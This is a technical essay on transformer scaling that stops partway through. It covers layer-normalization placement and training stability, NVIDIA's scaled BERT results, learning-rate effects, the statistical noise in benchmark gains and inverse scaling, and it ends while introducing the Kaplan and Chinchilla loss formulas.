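In BERT's original "post" layout, a layer turns its input x into an output x′ as follows:

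y = LN(x + Attention(x))

x′ = LN(y + FeedForward(y))

In the "pre" layout, which GPT-2 uses, the normalization applies only to what each sub-layer reads:

y = x + Attention(LN(x))

x′ = y + FeedForward(LN(y))

One more normalization follows the last layer.

The two layouts behave differently in training. To adjust the weights, the optimizer needs a gradient for each of them, a number that indicates how the loss would respond to a small change in that weight. Training software calculates gradients from the output back to the input, and at each sub-layer F it multiplies by the derivative of whatever that sub-layer did:

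pre: 1 + F′

post: LN′ × (1 + F′)

In the pre layout, the 1 passes a copy of the gradient back unchanged through any number of layers. The post layout sends the whole gradient through the normalization, whose derivative LN′ is roughly 1/σ, so the longer the vectors are before normalization, the more the gradient shrinks.

Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, worked out what this means for a network with fresh random weights. In the post layout, each normalization resets the vectors, so their average squared length just before the last normalization in a layer is 1.5H at any depth. In the pre layout nothing resets the running sum, and after l layers its average squared length is between (1 + l/2)H and (1 + 3l/2)H. The final normalization then divides the gradients by an amount that grows with the square root of the depth. For the last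 feed-forward network in a model with L layers, the gradient is at most proportional to

post: H × √(ln H)

pre: H × √(ln H / L)

With 24 layers, the pre limit is about a fifth of the post limit. Xiong and colleagues also found that post gradients are large near the output and tend to shrink towards the input, while pre gradients are similar in every layer. With such large gradients near the output, a high learning rate can make a post model's training unstable in the first few steps. Training therefore has to start with a warm-up, a period in which the learning rate climbs slowly from almost zero.

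Their experiments fit this account. A post model that translated German into English scored about 34 on the BLEU scale, which measures overlap with human translations, with a warm-up of 4,000 steps, but only 8.45 without one. A pre model reached about 34 with no warm-up. For the smaller BERT, with 110 million parameters, training with the post layout diverged at a learning rate of 0.0003, so Xiong and colleagues used 0.0001. The pre layout worked at 0.0003 and reached the same validation loss in 500,000 updates instead of 700,000. Post models could train to some extent with a small, fixed learning rate, but much more slowly.

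Researchers disagree about whether gradients are the root of the problem. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) describes a rival explanation, the amplification effect. Post models depend more on the output of each sub-layer, and less on the input passed along unchanged, than pre models do, so a small change in the weights shifts their final prediction further. A training method based on this idea got post models to converge and outperform pre models.

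*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) estimates how much of the gradient survives along the path that skips the sub-layers. If a sub-layer's input and output are unrelated vectors of equal length, their sum is √2 times as long as either. Normalization shortens the sum by a factor of √2 and divides the gradient by the same factor, so after L sub-layers only 2^(−L/2) of the gradient remains. For BERT-large, which has 48 sub-layers, that fraction is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Yet BERT-large trains successfully, so the estimate must be too pessimistic for the network as a whole. Part of the gradient also flows back through the sub-layers, and optimizers such as Adam enlarge the steps for weights with tiny gradients.

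*Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account, based on left-to-right models with 48 layers. At initialization, when the weights are random, attention mixes each token's vector with an almost even average of the earlier ones, which makes the vectors more alike at every layer. Each layer of a post model adds the same amount of averaging, while in a pre model the amount shrinks with depth because the running sum grows and the attention output doesn't. During training, the vectors in a collapsing post model also grow longer before normalization. This makes gradients shrink geometrically as they pass back through the layers, so the early layers barely receive the signal that could make the vectors distinct again. A fully collapsed model can do no better than predict each token at its overall frequency in the training text. To test the effect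 of averaging, Wang and colleagues subtracted it from attention, and the vectors at initialization no longer grew more alike from layer to layer.

BERT-xlarge can't have collapsed that far, since a model that knew only word frequencies would hardly reach 80.5% on MNLI after fine-tuning. A bigger problem with applying these theories to it is that they mostly concern depth, and BERT-xlarge had the same 24 layers as BERT-large. In the formulas of Xiong and colleagues, doubling the width raises the gradient limit by the same factor in both layouts. So the theories don't explain why this model broke when it became wider, although they do explain why a post-layer-norm model is delicate.

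### NVIDIA's results from 336 million to 3.9 billion parameters

Shoeybi and colleagues trained three BERT-style models with the pre layout. The 1.3-billion-parameter model has 24 layers and a width of 2,048, the same as BERT-xlarge, and the largest has 48 layers and a width of 2,560.

| | 336 million | 1.3 billion | 3.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched / mismatched | 89.7 / 90.0% | 90.9 / 91.0% | 91.4 / 91.4% |
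| QQP | 92.3% | 92.6% | 92.7% |
| SQuAD 1.1, F1 / exact match | 94.2 / 88.0 | 94.9 / 89.1 | 95.5 / 90.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 / exact match | 88.1 / 84.8 | 90.2 / 87.1 | 91.2 / 88.5 |
| RACE, all questions | 83.0% | 87.3% | 89.5% |
| RACE, middle / high school | 86.9 / 81.5% | 90.4 / 86.1% | 91.8 / 88.6% |
| Held-out text, as published | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.16 |

(The mismatched half of MNLI uses kinds of text that don't appear in its training examples.)

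Every score improved at both steps, although the last gain on QQP was small enough that it could be luck. As with the GPT-2-style models, the gains per doubling in size shrank. On RACE, where they were largest, they fell from 2.2 points on the first step to 1.4 on the second.

The figures in the last row of the table may be losses rather than perplexities. Shoeybi and colleagues call them perplexities, but an NVIDIA article on the company's developer site gives the same three numbers as losses. A loss of 1.58 would be a perplexity of 4.85. "Loss" is the more plausible reading. The BERT models of Xiong and colleagues, a third of the size, reached a validation loss of 1.69 on a similar task, whereas a perplexity of 1.58 would mean a loss of only 0.46. NVIDIA also masked whole runs of words, which are harder to guess than single tokens, so its perplexity should be higher than the 3.23 of Devlin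 and colleagues, and 4.85 is. Read as losses, the figures fall by 0.14 and 0.09 per doubling, close to the 0.15 and 0.10 of NVIDIA's GPT-2-style models. The models rank in the same order either way.

It is also unclear how long the largest model had trained. Shoeybi and colleagues planned to train each model for 2 million steps, but write that the 3.9-billion-parameter model had completed 1.5 million and was still training. Their results table nonetheless lists the same number of training tokens for all three models. If the scores come from the unfinished run, they probably understate what the model could do, because it had seen a quarter less text than planned and its learning rate had not finished falling.

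ALBERT shares weights to save memory, but NVIDIA's models, which don't, were more accurate with less training compute. By NVIDIA's count, its 3.9-billion-parameter model used 52% of the training compute of the final ALBERT-xxlarge, which had processed three times as many tokens. NVIDIA's model scored 89.5% on RACE, against ALBERT's 86.5%. The 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 87.3% with roughly a sixth of ALBERT's compute.

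### Did the new layout cause the improvement?

Shoeybi and colleagues call the placement of layer normalization "critical" to scaling BERT. Their direct evidence is a comparison of training loss at two sizes. The original layout trained well at 336 million parameters but was unstable at 752 million, where the pre-normalization layout trained smoothly and reached a lower loss. They report no accuracy for the original layout at 752 million parameters and no run of it at 1.3 billion.

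For that size we have to compare across laboratories, where much else changed:

| | BERT-xlarge (Google) | 1.3-billion model (NVIDIA) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Post | Pre |
| Training text | 16 GB | 174 GB |
| Sequences per step | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Training steps | 125,000 | 2 million |
| Sequences in total | 512 million | 2,048 million |
| Optimizer and peak learning rate | LAMB, 0.00176 | Adam, 0.0001 |
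| RACE | 39.7% or 54.3% | 87.3% |

Comparing the smaller models gives a rough idea of how much the extra text and training contributed. At about 335 million parameters, where both layouts are stable, NVIDIA's model scored 83.0% on RACE and Google's scored 73.8%. That 9-point gap is larger than the 6.5 points NVIDIA gained by making its model almost 12 times bigger. The new layout probably explains little of the gap, because RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT-large that keeps the post layout, scored 83.2% after more training on more text.

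At 1.3 billion parameters, the gap between the laboratories' models was 33 or 48 points, depending on which figure for BERT-xlarge is right. If text and training length again accounted for about 9 points, whatever made BERT-xlarge fail accounted for some 24 to 38. The layout may have been the cause, but the learning rate, optimizer and batch size changed at the same time and may also have contributed.

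NVIDIA's run at 752 million parameters is good evidence that the layout mattered, since the original layout was unstable even in NVIDIA's setup. But there were other possible fixes. ALBERT-xlarge, which had the same width as BERT-xlarge and used the original layout and Google's learning rate, trained well once its layers shared weights. A lower learning rate might also have fixed BERT-xlarge, but neither team reports trying one.

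### Learning rates that suit the size of the model

There is a simple reason to suspect the learning rate. Adam, the most common optimizer, moves each weight by an amount close to the learning rate, almost regardless of how large the gradient is. Each number that a layer produces is a sum of H inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The changes to those weights tend to push the sum in the same direction, so one training step shifts it by roughly

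shift ≈ H × learning rate × typical input

Doubling the width therefore doubles the shift. A learning rate that was just low enough for BERT-large may be too high for BERT-xlarge, and Lan and colleagues used the same rate for both. (Their optimizer, LAMB, sets each step in proportion to the size of a layer's existing weights, so the factor need not be exactly two.)

*Tensor Programs V* (2022) offers a systematic correction called the maximal update parametrization (μP). It adjusts the initial weights and learning rate of each kind of weight matrix as the width H changes, so that one training step has about the same effect in a narrow network as in a wide one. With Adam, the learning rate for the matrices inside the layers falls in proportion to 1/H. Developers can then search for good settings on a small model and use them on a large one without another search. The method worked for machine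 translation, language-model pretraining and image classification.

Deeper models need a correction of their own. *Don't be lazy* (2025) trained models of different depths on 300 million tokens each and found that the best learning rate shifted as layers were added, both with standard settings and with μP. When deeper models used the best settings for a two-layer model, loss did not improve consistently with depth. This is BERT-xlarge's problem on a smaller scale. The paper's remedy, CompleteP, multiplies the output of each sub-layer by 1/L, where L is the number of layers, before adding it to the running sum, and adjusts the learning rates to match. With a milder version that uses 1/√L, the best learning rate still shifted with depth.

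The same effect could distort NVIDIA's BERT series. Like its GPT-2-style series, it used one peak learning rate (here 0.0001) at all three sizes. The published results don't show whether this makes the gain from size look too big or too small.

### Fairer comparisons in deep models

In *KiteNorm*, Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues (2026) trained 48-layer left-to-right transformers in several layouts. They searched for the best learning rate for each layout separately, which NVIDIA didn't do, and ran each layout three times from different random starting weights.

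| Layout | Best learning rate | Perplexity over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Post | 0.0005 | 24.81–24.88 |
| Pre, with GPT-2's initial weights | 0.005 | 20.24–20.34 |
| KEEL (modified post) | 0.005 | 20.32–20.42 |
| KiteNorm (modified post) | 0.005 | 19.08–19.16 |

Even at its best learning rate, which was a tenth of the pre layout's, the ordinary post layout had a loss 0.2 higher. That difference is many times the variation between runs. This supports Shoeybi and colleagues' main point that the layout itself matters in a large model, although the evidence comes from a different kind of model and from depth rather than width.

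But the best result in the table belongs to a post layout. Chen and Wei's design, KEEL, multiplies the input x by the number of sub-layers before adding the sub-layer's output, and normalizes the sub-layer's input as well. By their calculation, a network with 48 sub-layers then keeps about 99% of the gradient along the skipping path instead of 6 × 10⁻⁸. They trained networks with more than 1,000 sub-layers this way. KiteNorm multiplies the sub-layer's output by 1/(2L), where 2L is the number of sub-layers. The two versions give the same result, because normalization removes any overall scale:

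LN(a × x + F) = LN(x + F/a)

So work on gradients, collapsing vectors and learning rates has led to much the same remedy of making each sub-layer's contribution smaller as the network gets deeper. KiteNorm also adds a penalty to the loss when the variance of the vectors before normalization exceeds 1. Without the penalty, a 96-layer model diverged late in training.

Comparisons of these designs with the pre layout have given different results. Chen and Wei report that KEEL beat the pre layout at every depth from 64 to 1,024 sub-layers, but Trochelmann and colleagues found the two practically level at 48 layers. *SpanNorm* (2026), which covers another modified layout, reports average gains of 1.0 to 2.5 points in models with 740 million to 5 billion parameters. In the same experiments, models with the ordinary post layout failed to converge.

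The learning rate can change which design performs better. Trochelmann and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models at five learning rates. At the lowest rate, 0.0002, the pre layout had a perplexity of 16.0 and KiteNorm had 17.4. With each design at its best rate, KiteNorm had the lower perplexity, 14.9 compared with 15.5. At the highest rate, 0.005, the pre layout diverged and KiteNorm reached 16.1.

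A poorly chosen learning rate can also ruin a model with a sound layout. In another experiment, Trochelmann and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters and the pre layout on the same text at different learning rates. At a rate of 0.002, the model correctly answered 44.3% of the questions in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, most with four options. At 0.005, training diverged and the model scored 28.4%, close to chance. If the bad run had been the largest model in a published series, the chart would have shown accuracy falling sharply at 1 billion parameters.

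Trochelmann and colleagues trained models from 3 to 96 layers, trying five learning rates at each depth and keeping the best. Deeper models reached substantially lower loss with both the pre layout and KiteNorm. The deeper models were also trained on more tokens, so the improvement isn't due to size alone, but there was no sign of a depth at which models got worse.

Premise 1, that larger models reach lower loss, therefore depends on training settings that suit each size. When a larger model does worse, the pretraining loss is the first thing to check. BERT-xlarge was worse at its pretraining task, which pointed to a problem with the training. GPT-3's zero-shot accuracy on BoolQ also fell between 13 and 175 billion parameters, but its loss kept improving, so that drop needs a different explanation.

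## What "improves with size" means: noise, single questions and whole tasks

Shoeybi and colleagues wrote that their BERT-style models improved "in all cases" as size increased. A statement like this can mean at least four things:

- The average score over many tasks rises with size.
- The score on each task rises.
- The larger model does at least as well on every single question.
- The expected score rises, meaning the average over many training runs that differ only in their random choices.

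There is good evidence that average and expected scores rise with model size, though scores on individual tasks sometimes fall. Larger models do not do better on every question. A model may score five points higher on a test than a smaller one and still miss hundreds of questions that the smaller one gets right. A small gain between two training runs may also be luck.

### How much of a gain could be luck

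A test set is a sample of all the questions its designers could have asked, and another sample would give a slightly different score. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

For the gap between two models, the squares of the two standard errors add up. If the models were equally good, a gap of more than two standard errors would turn up only about one time in twenty. For NVIDIA's step from 1.3 to 3.9 billion parameters, the calculation gives:

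| Test | Questions | Gain (points) | Standard error | Gain ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 40,430 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| MNLI (matched) | 9,815 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 1.2 |
| SQuAD 1.1 (exact match) | 10,570 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 2.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (exact match) | 11,873 | 1.4 | 0.42 | 3.3 |
| RACE | 4,934 | 2.2 | 0.64 | 3.4 |

The QQP gain amounts to about 40 question pairs out of 40,430 and could easily be luck. The RACE gain is hard to put down to luck even though the test has only an eighth as many questions. (Several RACE questions share each passage, so the true standard error is somewhat larger than 0.64.)

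The same calculation helps with the dispute over LAMBADA, which has 5,153 test passages. NVIDIA's gain between 2.5 and 8.3 billion parameters is five standard errors. Microsoft's model gained a further 1.5 points, which is only 1.6 standard errors, so the true gain could have been anything from zero to about 3 points. Bisk and colleagues drew a conclusion about the future of scaling from a difference that this test could barely detect.

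All five scores in the table rose. If the last step in size had made no difference and the tests were independent, that would happen by luck one time in 32. But the tests all use the same pretrained model, so they aren't independent, and one lucky pretraining run could raise every score.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

The calculation above treats the two scores as if they came from different questions. When both models take the same test, we can ignore every question that both get right or both get wrong. Suppose the smaller model alone is right on b questions and the larger model alone on c. Then

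gain = (c − b) / n

standard error ≈ √(b + c) / n

McNemar's test uses this idea. It checks whether a fair coin could plausibly have split the disagreements so unevenly. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) compares two BERT models on MNLI. Only the larger model was right on 7% of questions, and only the smaller was right on 4.5%. With 10,000 questions, the standard error of the 2.5-point gain would be about 0.34 points using the paired formula and 0.54 using the unpaired one.

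Shoeybi and colleagues did not publish the answers to individual questions, but we can work out how much the models could have disagreed before each gain might be noise. On RACE the two larger models got 12.7% and 10.5% of the questions wrong, so they disagreed on at most 23.2%, or 1,145 questions. Even at that maximum, a net gain of 109 questions would be 3.2 standard errors. The gain on QQP would reach two standard errors only if the models disagreed on no more than about 400 pairs, or 1%. That is implausibly few, given that when Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT twice on MNLI, a harder test, the two copies disagreed on about 8% of the questions. NVIDIA's MNLI gain is harder to judge, because it would reach two standard errors if the models disagreed on less than about 6% of the questions.

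Current chatbots add another source of luck, since they usually pick each token at random according to its probability. The same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. The law of total variance connects them:

total variance = average variance within a question + variance between questions

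Running each question many times and averaging the results reduces the prediction noise but not the data noise, because the questions stay the same. Comparing two models question by question reduces the data noise in the difference between them, since models of similar overall accuracy tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, this paired comparison can detect differences several times smaller than an unpaired one can.

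### Training the same model again

Even a test with unlimited questions would compare only two particular sets of weights. Pretraining starts from random weights and presents the text in random order, and fine-tuning adds its own random choices. A random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, fixes these choices. Shoeybi and colleagues report only one pretraining run at each size, so their five fine-tuning runs show only the variation from fine-tuning.

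Zhong and colleagues measured what NVIDIA could not afford to. They pretrained BERT at five sizes, with ten seeds for each, and fine-tuned every pretrained model five times on each task. That made 50 fine-tuned models per size and task. LARGE, at about 335 million parameters, is roughly 30 times the size of MINI. The average accuracies were:

| | MINI | SMALL | MEDIUM | BASE | LARGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
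| Layers, width | 4, 256 | 4, 512 | 8, 512 | 12, 768 | 24, 1,024 |
| MNLI | 74.3% | 76.7% | 78.9% | 81.2% | 83.8% |
| QQP | 87.3% | 88.7% | 89.5% | 90.6% | 91.0% |
| SST-2 | 92.8% | 93.9% | 94.2% | 94.6% | 94.8% |

The averages rise at all twelve steps. This is the most direct evidence that the expected score improves with size, though only up to the size of BERT-large. (To save compute, the team pretrained on shorter passages than Google had, which cost its two largest models 2 to 3 points on MNLI.)

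The MNLI score of a single model varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 points, so the gap between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 points from chance differences in training alone. NVIDIA's last gain on MNLI was 0.5 points. If its models varied as much as these smaller ones, chance differences in training also make that gain uncertain.

Researchers with several runs can account for both kinds of luck together. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), which accompanied a public set of BERT models pretrained from different seeds, proposes a method called the Multi-Bootstrap. It draws a random sample of the seeds and of the test questions, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the gap between the two kinds of model. After many draws, the spread of the results shows how uncertain the gap is. The method can't make up for missing runs, so it would not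 fix a comparison with one pretraining seed per size.

Developers can roughly estimate this variation from a single training run by comparing its checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, ranged over 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of models with 1 billion parameters. They also trained ten such models from different starting weights and ten with the data in different orders. Benchmarks that varied a lot between these models also tended to vary a lot between the final checkpoints of one run (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order).

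Heineman and colleagues then divided the gap between the best and worst scores of 25 similar-sized models by the standard deviation of scores between checkpoints. For 1-billion-parameter models, the ratio was 27.9 on TriviaQA but only 1.2 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. If the larger of two small models scores lower on GSM8K, that is therefore very weak evidence that it is less accurate.

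They also name BoolQ as a test whose score varies a lot between checkpoints even though its sampling error is low. BoolQ has 3,270 questions, so GPT-3's zero-shot drop of 5.7 points is almost five standard errors, and the choice of questions can't explain it. But OpenAI reported only one model at each size, and a slightly earlier checkpoint might have shown a smaller or larger drop.

### Questions on which the larger model does worse

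Zhong and colleagues also used the 50 models per size to test the claim about single questions. They defined a model size's accuracy on a question as the share of its 50 models that answered correctly, then subtracted MINI's accuracy from LARGE's.

Some of these differences would be negative by chance alone. To find out how many, the team made two mixed groups, each with half of the MINI models and half of the LARGE ones. Any difference between the mixed groups is noise. For any cut-off t below zero, they proved that on average

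share of questions on which LARGE is truly worse ≥ share with a real difference of t or less − share with a mixed-group difference of t or less

The proof requires independent runs, but fine-tuned models that share a pretraining run aren't independent. The strict version therefore averaged the five fine-tuning runs from each pretraining run, leaving ten observations per size. On MNLI, LARGE trailed MINI by at least 40 percentage points on 4.22% of the questions, while the mixed groups produced such a gap on 0.35%. So LARGE was truly worse on at least about 3.9% of the questions, even though its overall accuracy was almost 10 points higher. Choosing the best cut-off after seeing the data inflates this bound by around a tenth. Across the three tasks, the lower bound was between 1% and 4%.

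On 0.91% of MNLI questions, LARGE's accuracy was at least 90 points below MINI's, so nearly all MINI models were right and nearly all LARGE models were wrong. The mixed groups produced almost no such cases.

To check whether the larger models were right and the answer key was wrong, one of the researchers relabelled a sample of the extreme cases, mixed with ordinary questions, without knowing which was which. On MNLI, the official label was clearly correct for 66% of the extreme cases and 86% of the ordinary ones. On QQP, the figures were 60% and 87%. Bad or debatable labels therefore explain part of the effect, but most of the extreme cases had sound labels. The researchers looked for a pattern in those and couldn't find one.

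They needed repeated training runs to show any of this. Two copies of BASE fine-tuned with different seeds disagreed on 8% of MNLI questions, but their total scores differed by only 0.1 points because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Comparing one small model with one large one will turn up plenty of questions on which the small one does better, but many of these results would change with another seed.

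Larger models didn't vary less between fine-tuning runs. LARGE got about 16% of MNLI answers wrong on average. Zhong and colleagues attribute 11 of those percentage points to consistent mistakes, 4 to variation between fine-tuning runs and less than 1 to variation between pretraining runs. MINI got 26% wrong, and variation between fine-tuning runs contributed slightly less than it did for LARGE.

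### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones on a whole kind of task, which researchers call inverse scaling. This matters more than doing worse on a few scattered questions. Unlike BERT-xlarge, the larger models in these cases improve on most other tasks.

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report on a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, that asked for such tasks. Eleven won prizes, and the organisers proposed four causes:

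- *Strong prior.* The model relies on text it has memorised instead of the instructions in the prompt. In the task Memo Trap, for example, the prompt asks for a famous saying with a different ending, and the model gives the usual one.
- *Unwanted imitation.* The model copies bad patterns from its training text, such as common errors in logic.
- *Distractor task.* The model solves an easier problem that resembles the real one. It may overlook a "not" and answer the question without it.
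- *Spurious few-shot.* The solved examples in the prompt happen to fit a wrong rule, and the model follows that rule.

In each case a larger model could do worse because it has become better at something else, such as remembering sayings or picking up patterns from examples. That makes the effect plausible, but we can't use the contest to estimate how common it is, because the entrants searched for tasks that would show it and the judges rewarded those that did.

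Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models on the eleven tasks and found that six became U-shaped, with accuracy falling as the models grew and then rising again. They suggest that a small model can do neither the real task nor the easier distractor task and so guesses, a medium-sized one can do only the distractor task, and a large one can identify the real task. If so, showing the model what the real task is should help. When the researchers put one solved example in front of each question, all the tasks became U-shaped or flat.

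A forecast made from the falling part of the U-shaped curve would have been wrong about the larger models. McKenzie and colleagues also found the opposite pattern, in which performance rose with size and then fell, so a rising curve doesn't guarantee that larger models will do better.

Newer models handle many of the prize tasks well. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, ran recent reasoning models on nine of them and found nearly perfect accuracy for most models on two, Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. On most of the tasks, accuracy rose as the models reasoned for longer. The experiment varied reasoning length, not model size, so it doesn't show whether accuracy on these tasks would still fall with size among models of today's design.

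### Reversals on ordinary benchmarks

To measure how often performance gets worse with size, researchers need tasks that nobody chose to show that decline. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) used nine standard test sets for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They tested 19 models from four families (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2), with 1 to 241 billion parameters. Each model answered 29,386 questions.

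In their published scores, larger models within a family always do better on average, but not on every test set or type of question. The average over the nine test sets rises at every step in size in each family, 15 steps in all. For Qwen3-VL it goes from 65.4% to 72.9%, 74.6%, 76.4%, 78.1% and 80.7%. On the individual test sets, the score falls at 9 of the 135 steps. Qwen3-VL's score on BLINK, a test of visual perception, falls from 66.4% at 4 billion parameters to 65.9% at 8 billion and 62.4% at 30 billion before it recovers. Within BLINK, the 4-billion-parameter model solves 84% of the jigsaw questions and the 30-billion-parameter model solves 60%.

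Saxena and colleagues split the test sets into subtasks like this one and compared every pair of models within a family. They counted a reversal if the two models shared at least 20 questions and the smaller one was ahead by at least five. They found 375 reversals in 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. The rate was 3.3% (326 of 9,768) when the larger model had at least twice as many parameters, and 1.4% (9 of 666) between the smallest and largest models of a family.

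Many of these reversals could be luck. If two equally good models disagreed on 26 questions, a typical number for the weaker cases in the study, the smaller model would come out ahead by five or more about 16% of the time by chance. Only 16 of the 375 reversals remain significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%. Under the same test, the larger model has 2,478 significant wins. The correction is strict, and many subtasks have too few questions to pass it, so the true number of reversals is probably above 16, though it could be far below 375.

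The cases also overlap. Qwen3-VL's largest model did worse than all five smaller ones on questions about driving scenes, which counts as five reversals. Reversals that recur across model families are more persuasive. Thirteen subtasks showed reversals in at least three of the four families, and one BLINK subtask, on combining several views of a scene, showed them in all four.

In a few cases, the smaller model's lead is too large to dismiss. On the jigsaw questions, Qwen3-VL's 4-billion-parameter model was right 45 times where the 30-billion-parameter model was wrong, and the reverse happened 9 times. The larger model uses only 3 billion of its parameters on any one token, so it's debatable which is bigger. But the 32-billion-parameter model, which uses all its parameters, did almost as badly. In the Gemma family, the 4-billion-parameter model beat the 27-billion-parameter one by 39 points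 on 71 questions about basic economics.

These comparisons don't isolate size. Models sold under one name can also differ in their image-processing component, training data and later tuning. Only one version of each exists, so nobody can check how much the result depends on the random seed. Labels also affect measured accuracy. Three of the researchers examined 127 of the questions that the larger model had missed, and judged by majority vote that 84% were real mistakes and the rest had wrong or ambiguous labels.

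### Do larger models talk themselves out of the right answer?

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) argues that larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones because of the length of their answers. The study tested 31 text models, from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with at most 10 billion parameters did better on average than models with at least 70 billion, by an average of 28.4 points. The larger models did better on 715 problems.

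Hakim then gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models with different instructions. One version asked for short answers, such as a solution in under 50 words or an answer letter with one sentence of explanation.

| | Ordinary prompt | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Small models | 84.4% | 81.3% |
| Large models | 40.2% | 66.5% |
| Small models' lead | 44.2 points | 14.8 points |

The median answer from the large models shrank from 197 tokens to 78. On two benchmarks the large models moved ahead, by 7.7 points on GSM8K and 15.9 points on science questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. On BoolQ the gap hardly changed. A third version, which allowed no explanation, cut the overall gap to 7.8 points, but both groups were less accurate than with short answers.

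The result is interesting but hard to interpret because of how the study chose its problems. Two copies of BASE disagreed on 8% of MNLI questions. On the 4% or so that the first copy got right and the second got wrong, the first leads by 100 points, although neither is the better model. The lead would vanish if we fine-tuned two fresh copies. Because of this regression to the mean, if problems are selected because large models did badly on them, large models will look better on those problems under almost any new conditions. They can even move ahead of smaller models, since they normally lead on these benchmarks.

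The selection was also quite loose. Hakim describes 10 small models and 11 large ones, but the paper lists 19 models with at most 10 billion parameters and only four with 70 billion or more. With four large models, one model's mistake lowers the group's accuracy on a problem from 100% to 75%. A problem that 16 of the 19 small models and three of the four large ones solved would therefore count as inverse scaling. Hakim had no equivalent of the mixed groups that Zhong and colleagues used to measure how many such cases arise by chance. The significance tests comparing small and large models on the 115 problems can't rule out chance, because the selection guaranteed a gap.

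The short version of the prompt also asked for a letter, while the ordinary multiple-choice prompt didn't tell the model how to present its answer. The scoring program marked a response wrong if it could not find an answer in it, and a 512-token limit could cut off long responses. Large models may therefore have gained partly by stating their answers in a form the program recognised. In a manual check of 200 random responses, the program had read 98.5% correctly, but responses to the selected problems might be harder to read. Hakim also cautions that the reduction in the gap is an upper estimate, because the large models in this experiment were unusually prone to long answers.

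Saxena and colleagues instead prompted their models to reason step by step, after a first round in which the models had answered with just a letter or a short phrase. The smaller models' median lead fell from eight questions to zero. Of the 375 reversals, 96 persisted and 101 switched direction. The smaller models became less accurate in 251 of the cases, which accounts for part of the change.

So the gap shrank when models were asked to explain less in one study and more in the other. Both effects could be real, since the tasks and models were different, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. A simple control would be to reword the prompt without changing the answer length and see how much the gap still shrinks. Saxena and colleagues did something similar for their six strongest BLINK cases by changing the order of the answer options, and the smaller model stayed ahead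 every time. For the 115 text problems, a fairer test would use some of the models to select the problems and others to measure the effect of short answers.

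## How parameters trade against data and compute

NVIDIA's larger GPT-2-style models had more compute as well as more parameters, so we can't tell from their scores which of the two lowered the loss. Separating the two effects requires training many models with different combinations of size and training tokens. Researchers at OpenAI did this in 2020, and researchers at DeepMind in 2022. Both groups found that adding parameters lowers the loss, but by less and less if the amount of text stays the same. But they gave very different advice on how to split a compute budget between parameters and tokens, and OpenAI's advice, which influenced the size of GPT-3, turned out to be wrong.

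### Two formulas for the loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained left-to-right transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When text was plentiful and training was long, the loss followed a power law in the parameter count:

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Each doubling of N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95. A further formula covers limited text, with U as the number of distinct tokens in the dataset:

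L = [(6.4 × 10¹³ / N)^0.74 + 1.8 × 10¹³ / U]^0.103

If the number of parameters, N, keeps growing while the amount of training text, U, stays fixed, the N term shrinks towards zero and the loss levels off at a value set by the U term. By this estimate, a model eight times as large needs about five times as much text to keep a shortage of text from raising its loss.

With unlimited parameters and text, the predicted loss goes to zero, as if a perfect model would always know the next word. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the trend had to flatten out somewhere. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a constant for this. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted

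L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text can usually continue in several ways. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and it would remain even after perfect training. B/D^β is the extra loss from stopping after D tokens. The formula assumes the D tokens are all fresh, since none of the training runs went through its text more than once.

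The published constants were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 data points from one of the paper's charts and found that the published curve fitted them badly. The DeepMind team had averaged the fitting errors over the models instead of adding them up, and with such small numbers the fitting program stopped too early. Rounding the constants for publication made the fit worse still. The corrected formula is

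L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

The constant 1.817 has a standard error of 0.03, so predictions far outside the tested range are rough.

### More parameters on the same text

GPT-3 and several other very large models of 2020 to 2022 were each trained on about 300 billion tokens. The table shows the loss that the corrected formula predicts for models of increasing size trained on that much text. The last column shows the predicted loss if the amount of text grows too, at 20 tokens per parameter.

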